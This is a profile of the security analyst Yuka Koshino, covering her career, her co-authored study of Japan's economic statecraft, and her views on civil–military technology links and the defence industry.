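# Yuka Koshino: career and work on Japanese security, economic power and technology

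## Who is Yuka Koshino, and what posts has she held?

Yuka Koshino is a Japanese security analyst who works on Japan's foreign relations and defence policy, US alliances in the Indo-Pacific, and how technology and trade have become security questions. From 2020 to 2023 she was a researcher at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank on defence and security. Both of her books come from that period.

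She has since moved into venture capital. *Navigating the New Era of Defense Industrial Strategies* (Watanabe, Ikegami and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a symposium held in Tokyo on 10 December 2025, lists her as "Principal, Ferocity Capital", her latest confirmed post, and as a former research fellow of the IISS. Some biographies are out of date, including The Portobello Bookshop's author note, *Yuka Koshino*, which still describes her as an IISS fellow.

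Her job descriptions repeatedly mention economic security and economic statecraft. Economic security means protecting a country's supply chains, infrastructure and key technologies from disruption, coercion or leakage, for example by stockpiling a critical mineral in case its supplier stops exporting. Economic statecraft is a government's use of trade, investment, aid, rules or technology to reach foreign-policy goals, such as stopping exports to punish a neighbour.

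### Tokyo and Washington

Koshino graduated from Keio University in Tokyo with a law degree in 2016, after spending an academic year at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of the public record of her early career comes from *Yuka Koshino selected as API's Matsumoto-Samata Fellow and dispatched to UK's IISS*, an announcement by Asia Pacific Initiative, the Tokyo think tank that sent her to London in January 2020. According to the attached biography, she reported on Japanese politics, economics and business in Tokyo for the Wall Street Journal, the Economist and the Japan Times.

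Only Koshino's work for The Japan Times has dates. The newspaper's list of her articles, *Yuka Koshino*, has six news reports from September and October 2015, before she graduated. Two cover the protests outside the Diet, Japan's parliament, against that year's security bills, which allowed Japan's armed forces, in limited circumstances, to help defend an ally under attack. The student demonstrators she reported on called the bills unconstitutional. The other four are routine news stories on other subjects: a ranking of tourist sites that Hakodate topped for the second year running, a provincial city's attempt to attract residents with an online video, a public relations firm's purchase of a magazine publisher, and Shinichi Kitaoka's plans for development aid as the new head of the Japan International Cooperation Agency.

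She next appears in the same list in January 2021, this time as a commentator, with a piece on how Japan could help Britain deal with China. By then she had been at the IISS for a year.

After Keio, Koshino took a master's degree in Asian studies at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington. She also worked for two consultancies in the city: the Avascent Group, which specialises in defence and aerospace, and The Asia Group, which advises companies on business and politics in Asia. She analysed policy and business in Asia's high-tech and defence industries for them. This work gave her a background in the defence industry, as well as in defence policy, before she joined the IISS in London.

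Koshino's last job before London was as a research associate in the Japan Chair, the Japan research programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank. She managed projects and wrote analysis of US–Japan relations and American strategy in the Indo-Pacific. Her published biographies don't include the years of her consulting work or her time at CSIS, but both had ended by January 2020.

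### The Matsumoto-Samata Fellowship

Koshino went to London as the first holder of a Japanese fellowship, the Matsumoto-Samata Fellowship. The Asia Pacific Initiative set it up to send younger researchers to think tanks abroad, hoping to produce what it calls "next-generation leaders". The Initiative, founded in July 2017, is a think tank and forum whose stated aim is to uphold the liberal international order in the Asia-Pacific.

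The fellowship is named after its two funders, both from Japan's start-up world. Yasukane Matsumoto was chief executive of RakSul, an online printing company, and Anri Samata was general partner of ANRI, a venture capital firm.

Koshino was a fellow of the Initiative while working full-time at the IISS under an IISS title, and event biographies from those years tend to list both affiliations. The Portobello Bookshop dates the fellowship to 2020–21, the same years as her first IISS post.

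The Matsumoto-Samata fellowship continued after Koshino's term. Mariko Togashi, a former equity analyst, held it at the IISS for two years before moving to the Institute of Geoeconomics in January 2024, according to that institute's *Mariko Togashi*. Togashi had the same title as Koshino, Research Fellow for Japanese Security and Defence Policy, and worked on Japan's economic security policy.

### Two posts at the IISS

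The IISS is best known outside the field for the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly meeting of defence ministers and officials in Singapore, and *The Military Balance*, its annual survey of the world's armed forces. The survey lists each country's military personnel, ships, aircraft and other weapons, along with its defence spending.

Koshino joined the IISS as it was starting its Japan Chair Programme, a research programme on Japan that is separate from the Japan Chair she had worked for at CSIS. Its head, Robert Ward, has a background in economics. He had been editorial director of the Economist Intelligence Unit, lived in Japan from 1989 to 1996, and worked at a Japanese credit-rating agency. He also directs the institute's work on geo-economics, the study of how states use economic means for strategic ends. His interests include how global rules and standards are set and how economic coercion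 affects governments and companies.

Her first post, from 2020 to 2021, was Research Fellow for Japanese Security and Defence Policy. The job was to conduct independent research on that subject and on economic statecraft. She also contributed to *The Military Balance* and provided analysis for the projects of the institute's Defence and Military Analysis Programme.

In its announcement, the Asia Pacific Initiative called Koshino Research Fellow for "Japanese Security Policy and Defence Industry", but later biographies give the title as "Japanese Security and Defence Policy". The job description in the announcement does not mention industry and matches the later ones, so these are almost certainly two names for one post.

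Her second post, from 2022 to 2023, was Research Fellow for Security and Technology Policy, a title that did not mention Japan. Her work now covered security across the Indo-Pacific and the effect of emerging technologies on it, in both defence and geo-economics. She had the new title by 12 May 2022, when Reyes Marin photographed her at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan in Tokyo and gave it in the caption (*Implications for Japan of Russia's War on Ukraine*, 2022). She was still speaking on Japanese security, and her subject that day was what the war might mean for Japan, which had joined Western sanctions against Russia.

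In her second post, her research contributed to both the Defence and Military Analysis Programme and the Japan Chair Programme, according to *Matthieu Lebreton*, the Portobello Bookshop's note on the contributors to one of her books. She had worked for the same two teams since 2020, so her place within the institute changed less than the title suggests.

Routledge published both books while she held the second post. She co-wrote a study of Japan's economic power (2022) and co-edited a volume on Japan and the IISS (2023).

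### After the IISS

Koshino left the institute's research staff in 2023 but stayed affiliated with it as an associate fellow, a role for outside experts. Around this time she took up two other fellowships, neither of which is a full-time job.

One was with the International Strategy Forum, a programme for younger people in foreign policy and technology run by Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt. The other was a David Rockefeller Fellowship at the Trilateral Commission, a private forum that brings together politicians, business people and scholars from North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. *Activities*, the Commission's account of its work in the Asia-Pacific, describes the fellows as mid-career people from politics, economics, business, academia and the media. Each region selects its own fellows, who attend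 the Commission's annual plenary and its regional meetings for three years. The Org, a website of company and staff charts which may not be reliable, lists Koshino as starting in January 2024. If that is right, a normal term would finish around the end of 2026.

Koshino was at Ferocity Capital by 10 December 2025, and probably joined after leaving the IISS staff in 2023. "Principal" is usually a mid-level investment post at a venture capital firm, below partner.

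The firm's business is close to her research. Ferocity invests in cybersecurity and "deep tech", meaning companies built on new science or engineering, and describes its focus as "Resilience + Dual Use". Dual-use technologies, such as quantum sensors, drones and AI, have both civilian and military uses. The firm lists many fields, including biotechnology, new materials, manufacturing, data centres, agriculture, AI and defence. It offers to be a start-up's first investor, at the early stages called pre-seed, seed and series A, and can keep investing until the company goes public or is sold.

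The firm looks for companies in the United States, the European Union, Britain, and NATO and allied countries, and its own investors come from NATO and allied states. Defining both groups by military alliance is a security judgement as well as a commercial one.

According to *Ferocity Capital*, a secondary source from Altss' commercial database of investment firms, Kris Vulgan, Tal Mozes and Steve Wurzburg founded Ferocity in San Francisco in 2018. Vulgan advised in 2021 and 2022 on the creation of NATO's innovation fund and of DIANA, the alliance's accelerator for defence start-ups. Before Ferocity examines a company in detail, it asks at least two or three possible corporate customers whether they would want the product, and it goes ahead only if they show strong interest. It does not invest in consumer apps or cryptocurrency.

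Altss lists the three founders and the four partners who cover AI, life sciences, manufacturing and cybersecurity. Koshino is not among them, and there is no public information on which of the firm's investments she works on.

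## What does she argue about Japan's economic power?

Koshino gives her fullest answer in *Japan's Effectiveness as a Geo-Economic Actor* (2022), a short book she wrote with her IISS colleague Robert Ward. Koshino and Ward argue that Japan learned in the 2010s to use its economy to shape events abroad, and that it can keep doing so without becoming a full military power. They are less confident about technology, where they think Japanese habits and institutions hinder the country.

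The book is part of the Adelphi series, in which the IISS publishes short studies of strategic questions. Koshino and Ward share credit for every chapter, so the argument is by both of them.

### The question and the test

Japan has long been far stronger economically than militarily. Its 1947 constitution renounces war, and by political convention its governments kept defence spending at around 1% of GDP. Koshino and Ward ask how effective Japan can be as a "geo-economic actor" when it lacks the full range of tools other powers have.

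They separate geo-economics from mercantilism, where economic advantage is itself the goal. An aid programme that wins support for a trade rule Japan wants would count as geo-economics, but an export drive that only enriches Japanese firms would not. They treat economic security as a precondition because a state that cannot withstand hostile economic measures cannot use its own economic power well.

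To judge effectiveness, they look at what prompted each change in Japanese strategy, which tools the government used and how far it succeeded. They then examine the domestic obstacles: institutions, ideological divisions, capabilities and resilience. They do not use an index or score, so effectiveness remains a matter of judgement, and their method cannot show how much more effective Japan became between two dates.

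The question matters to them because of China, which became Japan's largest source of imports in 2002 and its largest export market by 2009. The two countries' defence budgets were similar in 2000, but China's was four times larger by 2020. Chinese spending on research and development rose tenfold between 2000 and 2017, while Japan's less than doubled. The Japanese government therefore faces a rival whose market Japan could not easily do without. China has also put direct economic pressure on Japan, as in 2010, when it blocked exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

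### A failure and a recovery in Southeast Asia

One of the book's early cases begins with a Japanese initiative that failed. In the mid-1960s, Japan's economy was growing by about 10% a year, and the government wanted to help build a more integrated Southeast Asia. In 1966 it convened the Ministerial Conference for the Economic Development of Southeast Asia, its first such international initiative since the Second World War.

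Koshino and Ward write that the conference never won much diplomatic support. The Vietnam War was at its height, and people in the region remembered the Japanese army's conduct and the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, imperial Japan's wartime scheme for integrating Asian economies. At the second meeting, in Manila, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines warned against any country trying to dominate the region economically. The conference last met in 1974. Koshino and Ward see its failure as a sign that Japan had neither the capacity nor the will to lead.

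Two American decisions in 1971 then shook Japan's confidence in its ally. President Richard Nixon announced an opening to China, telling the Japanese prime minister only minutes beforehand, and ended the dollar's convertibility into gold. The 1973 oil embargo did more damage. Japan, which imported 99.7% of its oil, most of it from the Middle East, fell into its deepest recession since 1945.

Prime Minister Fukuda Takeo tried again in 1977, also in Manila. Under what became known as the Fukuda Doctrine, Japan rejected any military role in Southeast Asia, promised "heart to heart" understanding and offered to be an equal partner of the region's countries and their association, ASEAN. To support this, the government announced that year that it would double its aid to the region by 1980. Koshino and Ward consider this Japan's first regional geo-economic strategy since the war. It reassured governments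 that Japan's role would be economic and moved policy beyond narrow commercial dealings with one country at a time.

A promise to double aid shows effort but not what Japan gained. Koshino and Ward cite better evidence of goodwill from a much later survey by the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research centre. In that survey, from late 2020 and early 2021, 67% of Southeast Asian respondents expressed confidence in Japan and 17% in China. The survey came four decades after the doctrine, so its results can't be credited to the doctrine.

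### Trade, infrastructure and rules under Abe

The book's main example of success is Abe Shinzo's second government, from 2012 to 2020. Koshino and Ward call it a "structural break" because Abe linked economic policy to security policy and built coalitions to balance China.

Trade is the strongest example. Japan had negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large regional trade agreement, with the United States and ten other countries. The United States withdrew in 2017, and the deal nearly collapsed. According to the Asia Pacific Initiative, Abe persuaded the other ten members to agree the following year on a successor, the CPTPP, which kept the high standards on tariffs and trade rules. The effect of Japanese diplomacy is fairly easy to see here, since the agreement survived the loss of its largest member.

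The authors stress how much Japan was already investing in Southeast Asia. As of mid-2021, its stock of investment in unfinished projects in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam stood at $259 billion, against China's $157 billion. Abe's government added a political purpose by promoting "quality infrastructure" as an alternative to China's Belt and Road Initiative, a global programme of development projects. It won the G20's support for the idea at Osaka in 2019. The authors' notes record that Japan lost the contract for Indonesia's first high-speed railway to China in 2015.

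From the 1980s, Japanese aid and corporate investment helped lay the foundations for China's modernisation, and therefore for the rivalry that now worries Japan.

Abe also tried to write rules for data. At the G20 summit in Osaka, his government launched talks on "Data Free Flow with Trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely under shared safeguards. This was a response to China's push for state control of the internet. The G20's support is weaker than a trade treaty because it isn't binding.

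### Technology and the obstacles at home

Koshino presented the book's chapter on obstacles at a University of Tokyo seminar on 28 July 2022. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *SSU Forum "Japan's Effectiveness as a Geo-Economic Actor"* (2022), she doubted that Japan's outward-looking diplomacy would last, citing its strict border closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. She also saw a gap between government and industry. A new economic division in the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy, had helped within government, but many industries remained unconvinced by official plans for 5G and AI.

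The book's notes give examples of what worried officials. In 2021 the press reported that the messaging service Line had exposed Japanese users' data to a Chinese affiliate, and that there were security fears about a stake that a unit of the Chinese company Tencent held in the online retailer Rakuten.

The other two obstacles she identified were Japan's anti-militarist culture, which keeps civilian and defence researchers apart, and the alliance with the United States. She said that coordinating economic security with Washington could expose differences between the allies and turn Japan inward. The book has older examples of the same problem. In 1962 Japanese firms began "friendly trade" with China under a private memorandum, but Koshino and Ward argue that the government was limited in how far it could go because it needed to stay aligned with the United States over Vietnam and wanted Okinawa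 back.

Trade friction within the US–Japan alliance led to a semiconductor agreement in 1986, and Koshino and Ward see strong similarities between that episode and the trade targets the Trump administration set for China in 2020. They cite a September 2021 Nikkei Asia report that investment by foreign governments was squeezing Japanese chipmakers. They also point to American export restrictions on Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and note that Japan, though a close ally, was not on a US "whitelist" for foreign investment in 2020.

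### Three futures

Koshino and Ward consider three paths for Japan. One is a return to being a quiet, reactive state, which they think unlikely because Japan would have to accept Chinese dominance of the region. Another is a "revolutionary" change, in which Japan would acquire offensive weapons and revive its defence industry. They expect this path would do the most for Japanese technology, and so for geo-economic power, but they also think it would require dismantling the "peace constitution" and would provoke a serious backlash at home.

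They expect Japan to take a middle path, coordinating economic policy with the United States and other partners much as it already manages the military alliance, and helping to set rules for trade, cyberspace and space. They think Japan can be "both evolutionary and effective", though less effective than it would be after revolutionary change. Koshino told the Tokyo seminar that this would depend on a healthy economy, continued investment in security, and better links between military and civilian work.

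Japan's policy soon mixed elements of the second and third paths. In December 2022 the government announced that it would acquire "counterstrike" missiles able to hit targets on an enemy's territory, and that it would raise defence-related spending to 2% of GDP by 2027. It did both without amending the constitution. The analysis had wrongly assumed that offensive weapons and constitutional upheaval would come together.

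### Praise and criticism

The publisher's description quotes two people who praise the book, and both have ties to it. Bill Emmott, who says that Japan "acts its true size" in economic statecraft, chaired the trustees of the IISS, which produced the book. Funabashi Yoichi, who calls it "groundbreaking", chaired the Asia Pacific Initiative, which had sent Koshino to London, and the authors interviewed him for the book. Emmott's claim is also stronger than the authors' own, since they spend a whole chapter on what holds Japan back.

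There seems to be no independent review. The closest challenge is a 2023 article on Japan's economic security policy in general, *State Transformation and Social Forces Under the Shadow of Economic Security*. It criticizes the many studies that explain the policy mainly through geo-economics and economic statecraft, as a state's calculated response to outside risk. The objection applies only partly to Koshino and Ward, who treat China's rise as the main driver of Japanese strategy but also give real weight to conflicts within Japan, including those between ministries, companies and scientists.

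### The 2022 Act and later evidence

Japan's parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022. It has four parts:

- Supply chains: the government designates critical products, such as semiconductors, batteries and antibiotics, and helps companies to secure supplies of them.
- Infrastructure: operators in fields such as electricity, telecommunications and finance must submit plans for screening before they install important equipment or outsource its maintenance.
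- Technology: the state funds research on advanced technologies and brings officials and researchers together to guide it.
- Patents: the government can keep patent applications secret when publication would endanger national security.

Most of this is defensive, but Japan also pursues "strategic indispensability". The Institute of Geoeconomics' *The shift from economic security to geoeconomics* explains this as making Japan so vital to supply chains that foreign governments would hesitate to coerce it. That brings Japanese policy closer to the book's subject, because a country that others depend on has power over them.

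Despite the policy, Japan's dependence on China for critical products has fallen little so far, according to Armstrong (2025), a study of economic security and semiconductor policy published by Columbia Business School. This does not refute the book, because Koshino and Ward never claimed that dependence was falling, and they cited a 2020 New York Times report that China's pull remained strong even as Japan paid firms to produce at home. It also does not contradict their verdict on the CPTPP, since a country can be good at writing trade rules while relying on a rival for materials. It does weaken the case for optimism about the future, which rests on resilience. However, the Act was less than three years old at the time, and companies take years to move suppliers.

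Armstrong (2024), in *Economic Security in Japan*, warns that policies meant to make the economy more resilient also risk making it less open, competitive and productive. If that is right, Japan could weaken the base of its power by trying to protect its economy. Koshino would have reason to take this warning seriously, since economic health comes first in her own list of conditions.

Chips are the most expensive test. Japan dominated the market for DRAM, a common type of memory chip, in the 1980s, but then began a long decline. The causes were trade friction with the United States, Korean competition, and a failure to adapt as the industry split between companies that design chips and "foundries" that manufacture them (Akabane, 2026). Japan's own process for making logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, has stalled at the 40-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer technology).

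After the global chip shortage of 2020, the government backed two projects. One is a joint venture with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in Kumamoto, making 12- to 28-nanometre chips for cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics. The other is Rapidus, a start-up aiming to make 2-nanometre chips. The Kumamoto plant fits the cooperative path that Koshino and Ward preferred, since Japan gained capacity by working with a partner's company. Rapidus is much riskier because it has to skip several generations of technology.

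### Britain as a partner

Koshino had applied the cooperative approach to Britain before the book appeared. In *How Japan can help the U.K. meet its China challenge*, a commentary for The Japan Times, Koshino (2021) argued that Britain and Japan could at last work together on China because their views of it had converged.

For years, Japanese officials had watched Britain court China for economic benefit, most visibly when it joined the Beijing-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015. By January 2021, Britain had condemned China's security law for Hong Kong, decided to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks by 2027 and introduced a bill to screen foreign investment. Koshino took these decisions to mean that the British government now put reducing its dependence on China ahead of the economic gains.

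She thought Japan could help Britain gain the base it needed in the Indo-Pacific after leaving the EU, by supporting its entry into the CPTPP and letting it benefit from the trust Japan had built with Southeast Asian governments. Britain also had no domestic maker of 5G network equipment. The Japanese company NEC offered an alternative to Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, and had set up a centre in Britain to develop it. Because American leadership was uncertain, she also wanted Britain and Japan to do more together in international institutions.

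Her immediate proposal was only for more bilateral talks about China. She admitted that Britain had yet to give its "Global Britain" slogan much substance, and that the pandemic and Brexit would absorb its attention. Her article says less about what Japan would get in return. RAND's *A Strong Japan-UK Alliance Needed to Counter China* (2021), published the following month and probably in response to her article, covered this by listing the British assets that Japan values: membership of NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence network, and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In December 2024, Britain became the first country to join the CPTPP after its founding members.

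## What has she said about defence and new technology?

Koshino's main argument about defence technology is that Japan keeps its scientists and its defence ministry too far apart. She made it in *Is Japan ready for civil–military ‘integration’?*, an IISS analysis of the ministry's 2021 White Paper. Civil–military integration means linking civilian research and industry with defence needs. Koshino thought the ministry wanted this but the rest of the government and the country's scientists were not ready. Her later public remarks on the subject are much shorter.

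### The case for closer links

Much of the foreign interest in the Japanese defence ministry's 2021 White Paper was about Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2021) highlighted the ministry's judgement that the military balance was "tilting in China's favor". Koshino thought the ministry's call to use more of Japan's advanced technology for defence also deserved attention.

The ministry expected the technology competition between the United States and China to intensify, and saw hypersonic weapons as a leading trend. These missiles fly at five times the speed of sound or more and can manoeuvre in flight, which makes them harder to track and intercept than ordinary ballistic missiles. According to Koshino, the Japanese and American governments believed such weapons could get past the missile defences meant to deter China in the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the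 Philippines.

Japan's defence research was small by comparison. The ministry admitted that it lagged behind Britain, the EU and South Korea, as well as the two great powers. It also had little money for basic research. Koshino concluded that it would need "spin-ons", civilian technologies that the armed forces adapt. The ministry had named AI and quantum technologies as candidates in earlier White Papers, and in 2021 it added 5G networks and 3D computing.

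The defence ministry's procurement arm, the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), had started to look for spin-ons, civilian technologies that could be adapted for defence. ATLA had a new director to follow scientific trends in Japan and abroad, and a new division to find defence uses for basic research by universities, companies and national laboratories. It had also opened a centre to develop equipment for newer fields of warfare, including space and cyberspace. Koshino considered the director and the division vital because the ministry could pay for so little basic research itself.

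In 2015 ATLA set up a fund for basic research with possible military uses, in fields such as sensors and advanced materials, but many universities refused to take part. ATLA raised the fund's budget from 600 million yen to 11 billion yen in 2017, yet the number of participating academic institutions kept falling. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, opposed their participation.

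Koshino also saw a problem in the defence minister's exclusion from the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which considers national science policy, including the five-year research plan. The minister had had no seat on the council since its creation in 2001. The law lets the prime minister invite any cabinet minister to join, so Koshino took the exclusion to be a political decision.

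She expected the separation to slow Japan's defence research and make it harder to keep up with the United States and China. She also warned that dual-use technology could leak to competitors, since some Japanese universities do world-class work in sensitive fields such as quantum technology. She repeated the warning at the University of Tokyo seminar in July 2022, arguing that civilian and defence organisations had to coordinate to keep sensitive technology in the country.

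Her argument about slower research is the stronger of the two. A ministry with few laboratories will have less technology to draw on if universities won't work with it. The link with leakage is less direct. Scientists who never deal with the ministry may not realise which of their results have military value, and officials who don't know about the research can't warn them. However, a government can protect sensitive research without asking universities to do defence work, as Japan does through the patent secrecy rules in the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. More defence projects on campus would also create more secrets to protect.

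### The scientists' objections

The Science Council's opposition goes back to the Second World War, when the government mobilised universities for the war effort. Scientists founded the council in 1949, and a year later it pledged never to take part in research for war. It made a similar pledge in 1967. In 2017, two years after ATLA opened its fund, the council issued a statement reaffirming both pledges and expressing concern about government intervention in the research that ATLA pays for.

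ATLA could address the concern over intervention, for example by guaranteeing that researchers can choose their methods and publish their results, but this would not persuade a scientist who believes that universities should never help to prepare for war. Koshino reported the objections but did not answer them. She described how refusal might harm Japan without weighing this against the harm that acceptance might do to the universities. The early history of the fund suggests that the objections were sincere, since universities still stayed away when it offered far more money.

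Dual-use technology makes the council's position harder to maintain. A quantum sensor that a university developed for hospitals with civilian money can also be used in a submarine. Refusing ATLA's grants keeps a university out of military projects but doesn't stop others from using its published results in weapons. This supports Koshino's view that Japan can't neatly separate civilian from military science. It doesn't settle the argument about funding, because funders can still influence which questions scientists study and how openly they discuss the answers.

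### What has changed since 2021

The decline in academic interest in the fund that Koshino described has since reversed. In fiscal 2025 universities, technical colleges and research institutes sent ATLA a record 123 applications, up from 44 the year before, according to Academic Jobs, a higher-education recruitment site. They made up more than a third of the 340 applications that year. Some academics may have changed their minds about defence research, and others may have needed the money.

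Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* reports that in July 2026 the government adopted a strategy calling for "organic links" between science and national security, at a meeting of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. The government plans to cooperate more closely with universities and companies on dual-use technology, and wants to build foundations for defence-related research at universities and national institutions.

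This largely answers Koshino's complaint. She wanted the defence minister on the council so that national science policy would take account of military needs, and defence research is now part of the strategy. But the government still has to turn the strategy into projects that scientists are willing to join.

Both changes are in the direction she favoured, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Japan's decision in 2022 to spend much more on defence are likelier explanations than her article.

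### Artificial intelligence

Koshino has said little in public about AI. In her analysis of the White Paper, she mentions it as one of several technologies that the ministry hoped to take from civilian research. At the Tokyo seminar, she said that many companies doubted the government's plans for AI. She also said that Japan should uphold existing international rules and take a leading role in creating norms for new areas such as AI and space.

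She thought that anti-militarism could limit Japan's competitiveness and its influence over rules for technology. The published summary of the seminar doesn't give her detailed reasoning. One possible reason is that a country with little experience of military technology has less expertise to offer when governments negotiate limits on it. But a reputation for military restraint might make it easier to win trust in such talks.

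In her remarks, she does not say what AI norms should contain. She has made no known public statement on autonomous weapons or on how Japan's armed forces should use AI.

### Ukraine and regional security

On 12 May 2022, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Koshino spoke at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan with Ward and Bill Emmott. The club had announced a discussion of how well Japan's grand strategy suited a changing security environment, and had highlighted both Japan's difficult choices over its energy investments in Russia and the partnership that Russia and China had declared in Beijing on 4 February. No published account quotes her remarks.

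Her second book, *Japan and the IISS* (2023), is about the connection between Western and Japanese strategic thought from the Cold War onwards. Koshino co-edited it with Ward and Matthieu Lebreton, and the Japan America Society of Chicago's listing doesn't credit her with a separate chapter. It isn't clear what she wrote for the book, if anything, so it is a poor guide to her own views.

In 2023 she and Ward also hosted episodes of *Japan Memo*, a podcast about Japan's foreign and security policy. One episode was about Japan's response to "grey-zone" situations in the Indo-Pacific (Chartable, 2023). These involve coercion that stops short of an armed attack, such as repeatedly sending coastguard ships into disputed waters. The guests were Kotani Tetsuo, a professor of global studies at Meikai University, and Lynn Kuok, a specialist in Asia-Pacific security at the IISS. In another episode,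 Koshino and Ward spoke to Sujan Chinoy, the head of an Indian defence research institute.

### Start-ups and established contractors

Koshino was working in venture capital by the time she took part in the December 2025 symposium of the National Institute for Defense Studies, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. She was a discussant in the session on trends in the global defence industry, where her role was to summarise two papers and help start the discussion.

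Christine Michienzi, an associate of the Washington think tank CSIS, had compared the defence industrial strategies of the United States, the EU, Japan and Australia. All four were reacting to China's rise and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and all wanted safer supply chains and closer work with allies. They differed in the size of their industries and in how self-sufficient they wanted to be. Michienzi described Japan as trying to overcome limits imposed by its pacifism and by an industry focused on the home market. Australia had put more effort into buying equipment quickly, even if it was imperfect.

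The other paper was by Luis Simón, who directs a security research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. He argued that Europe and US allies in the Indo-Pacific must both prepare for long wars of attrition, and that the United States might not be able to deter or fight wars in both regions at once. European companies had advanced technology but could not make enough ammunition and missiles. He favoured cooperation between the regions, with the method and degree of standardisation depending on the technology.

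Hwang Inbin of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses asked whether American allies could keep pace with advances in the United States. Koshino followed with a related question about how traditional prime contractors see the growing role of start-ups in developing technology. Prime contractors are the large companies that hold the main contracts for weapons and bring in smaller suppliers. Her question was closely related to her job, since her firm invests in dual-use start-ups.

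Michienzi replied that the United States was already putting civilian technology, including products from start-ups, directly into military equipment. She said some traditional contractors had struggled to keep up and would need time to adapt. Simón, mainly answering Hwang's question, said Europe had not matched the American pace, partly because its defence industry was still fragmented between countries and sectors. He expected European companies to keep working with the United States to develop and produce advanced weapons. The published summary includes no opinion from Koshino on how contractors should treat start-ups.

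Another speaker, Trevor Taylor of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, said that civilian commercial technologies now make up more than 90% of defence technologies. This figure supports the starting point of her analysis of the White Paper. If it is roughly right, no defence ministry can rely mainly on its own laboratories.

In the symposium's keynote paper, Watanabe and Ikegami raise a difficulty that she had not discussed. They point out that Japan has already had success with spin-ons from civilian industry. In the 1980s, its strong consumer electronics industry helped it develop the radar and composite materials for the F-2 fighter. But they think this model is now breaking down as Japan's economy stagnates and its industry changes.

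Much of their concern is with ordinary products. Japanese makers of specialised materials and components often depend on mass-market orders to keep their factories busy and pay for skilled staff and research. If cheaper foreign competitors take those orders, a company may have to close a plant that also makes parts for missiles or aircraft. One foreign country already has more than 70% of the world drone market, and reliance on it for key components such as batteries exceeds 80%.

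Japan could therefore bring scientists and defence officials together, as Koshino recommended, and still lack the factories to make what they design. The keynote paper mainly recommends that the government act as a guaranteed customer, with multi-year contracts and minimum purchases. For start-ups, it recommends more flexible contracts and open technical standards, so the armed forces can add a new component without redesigning the whole system.
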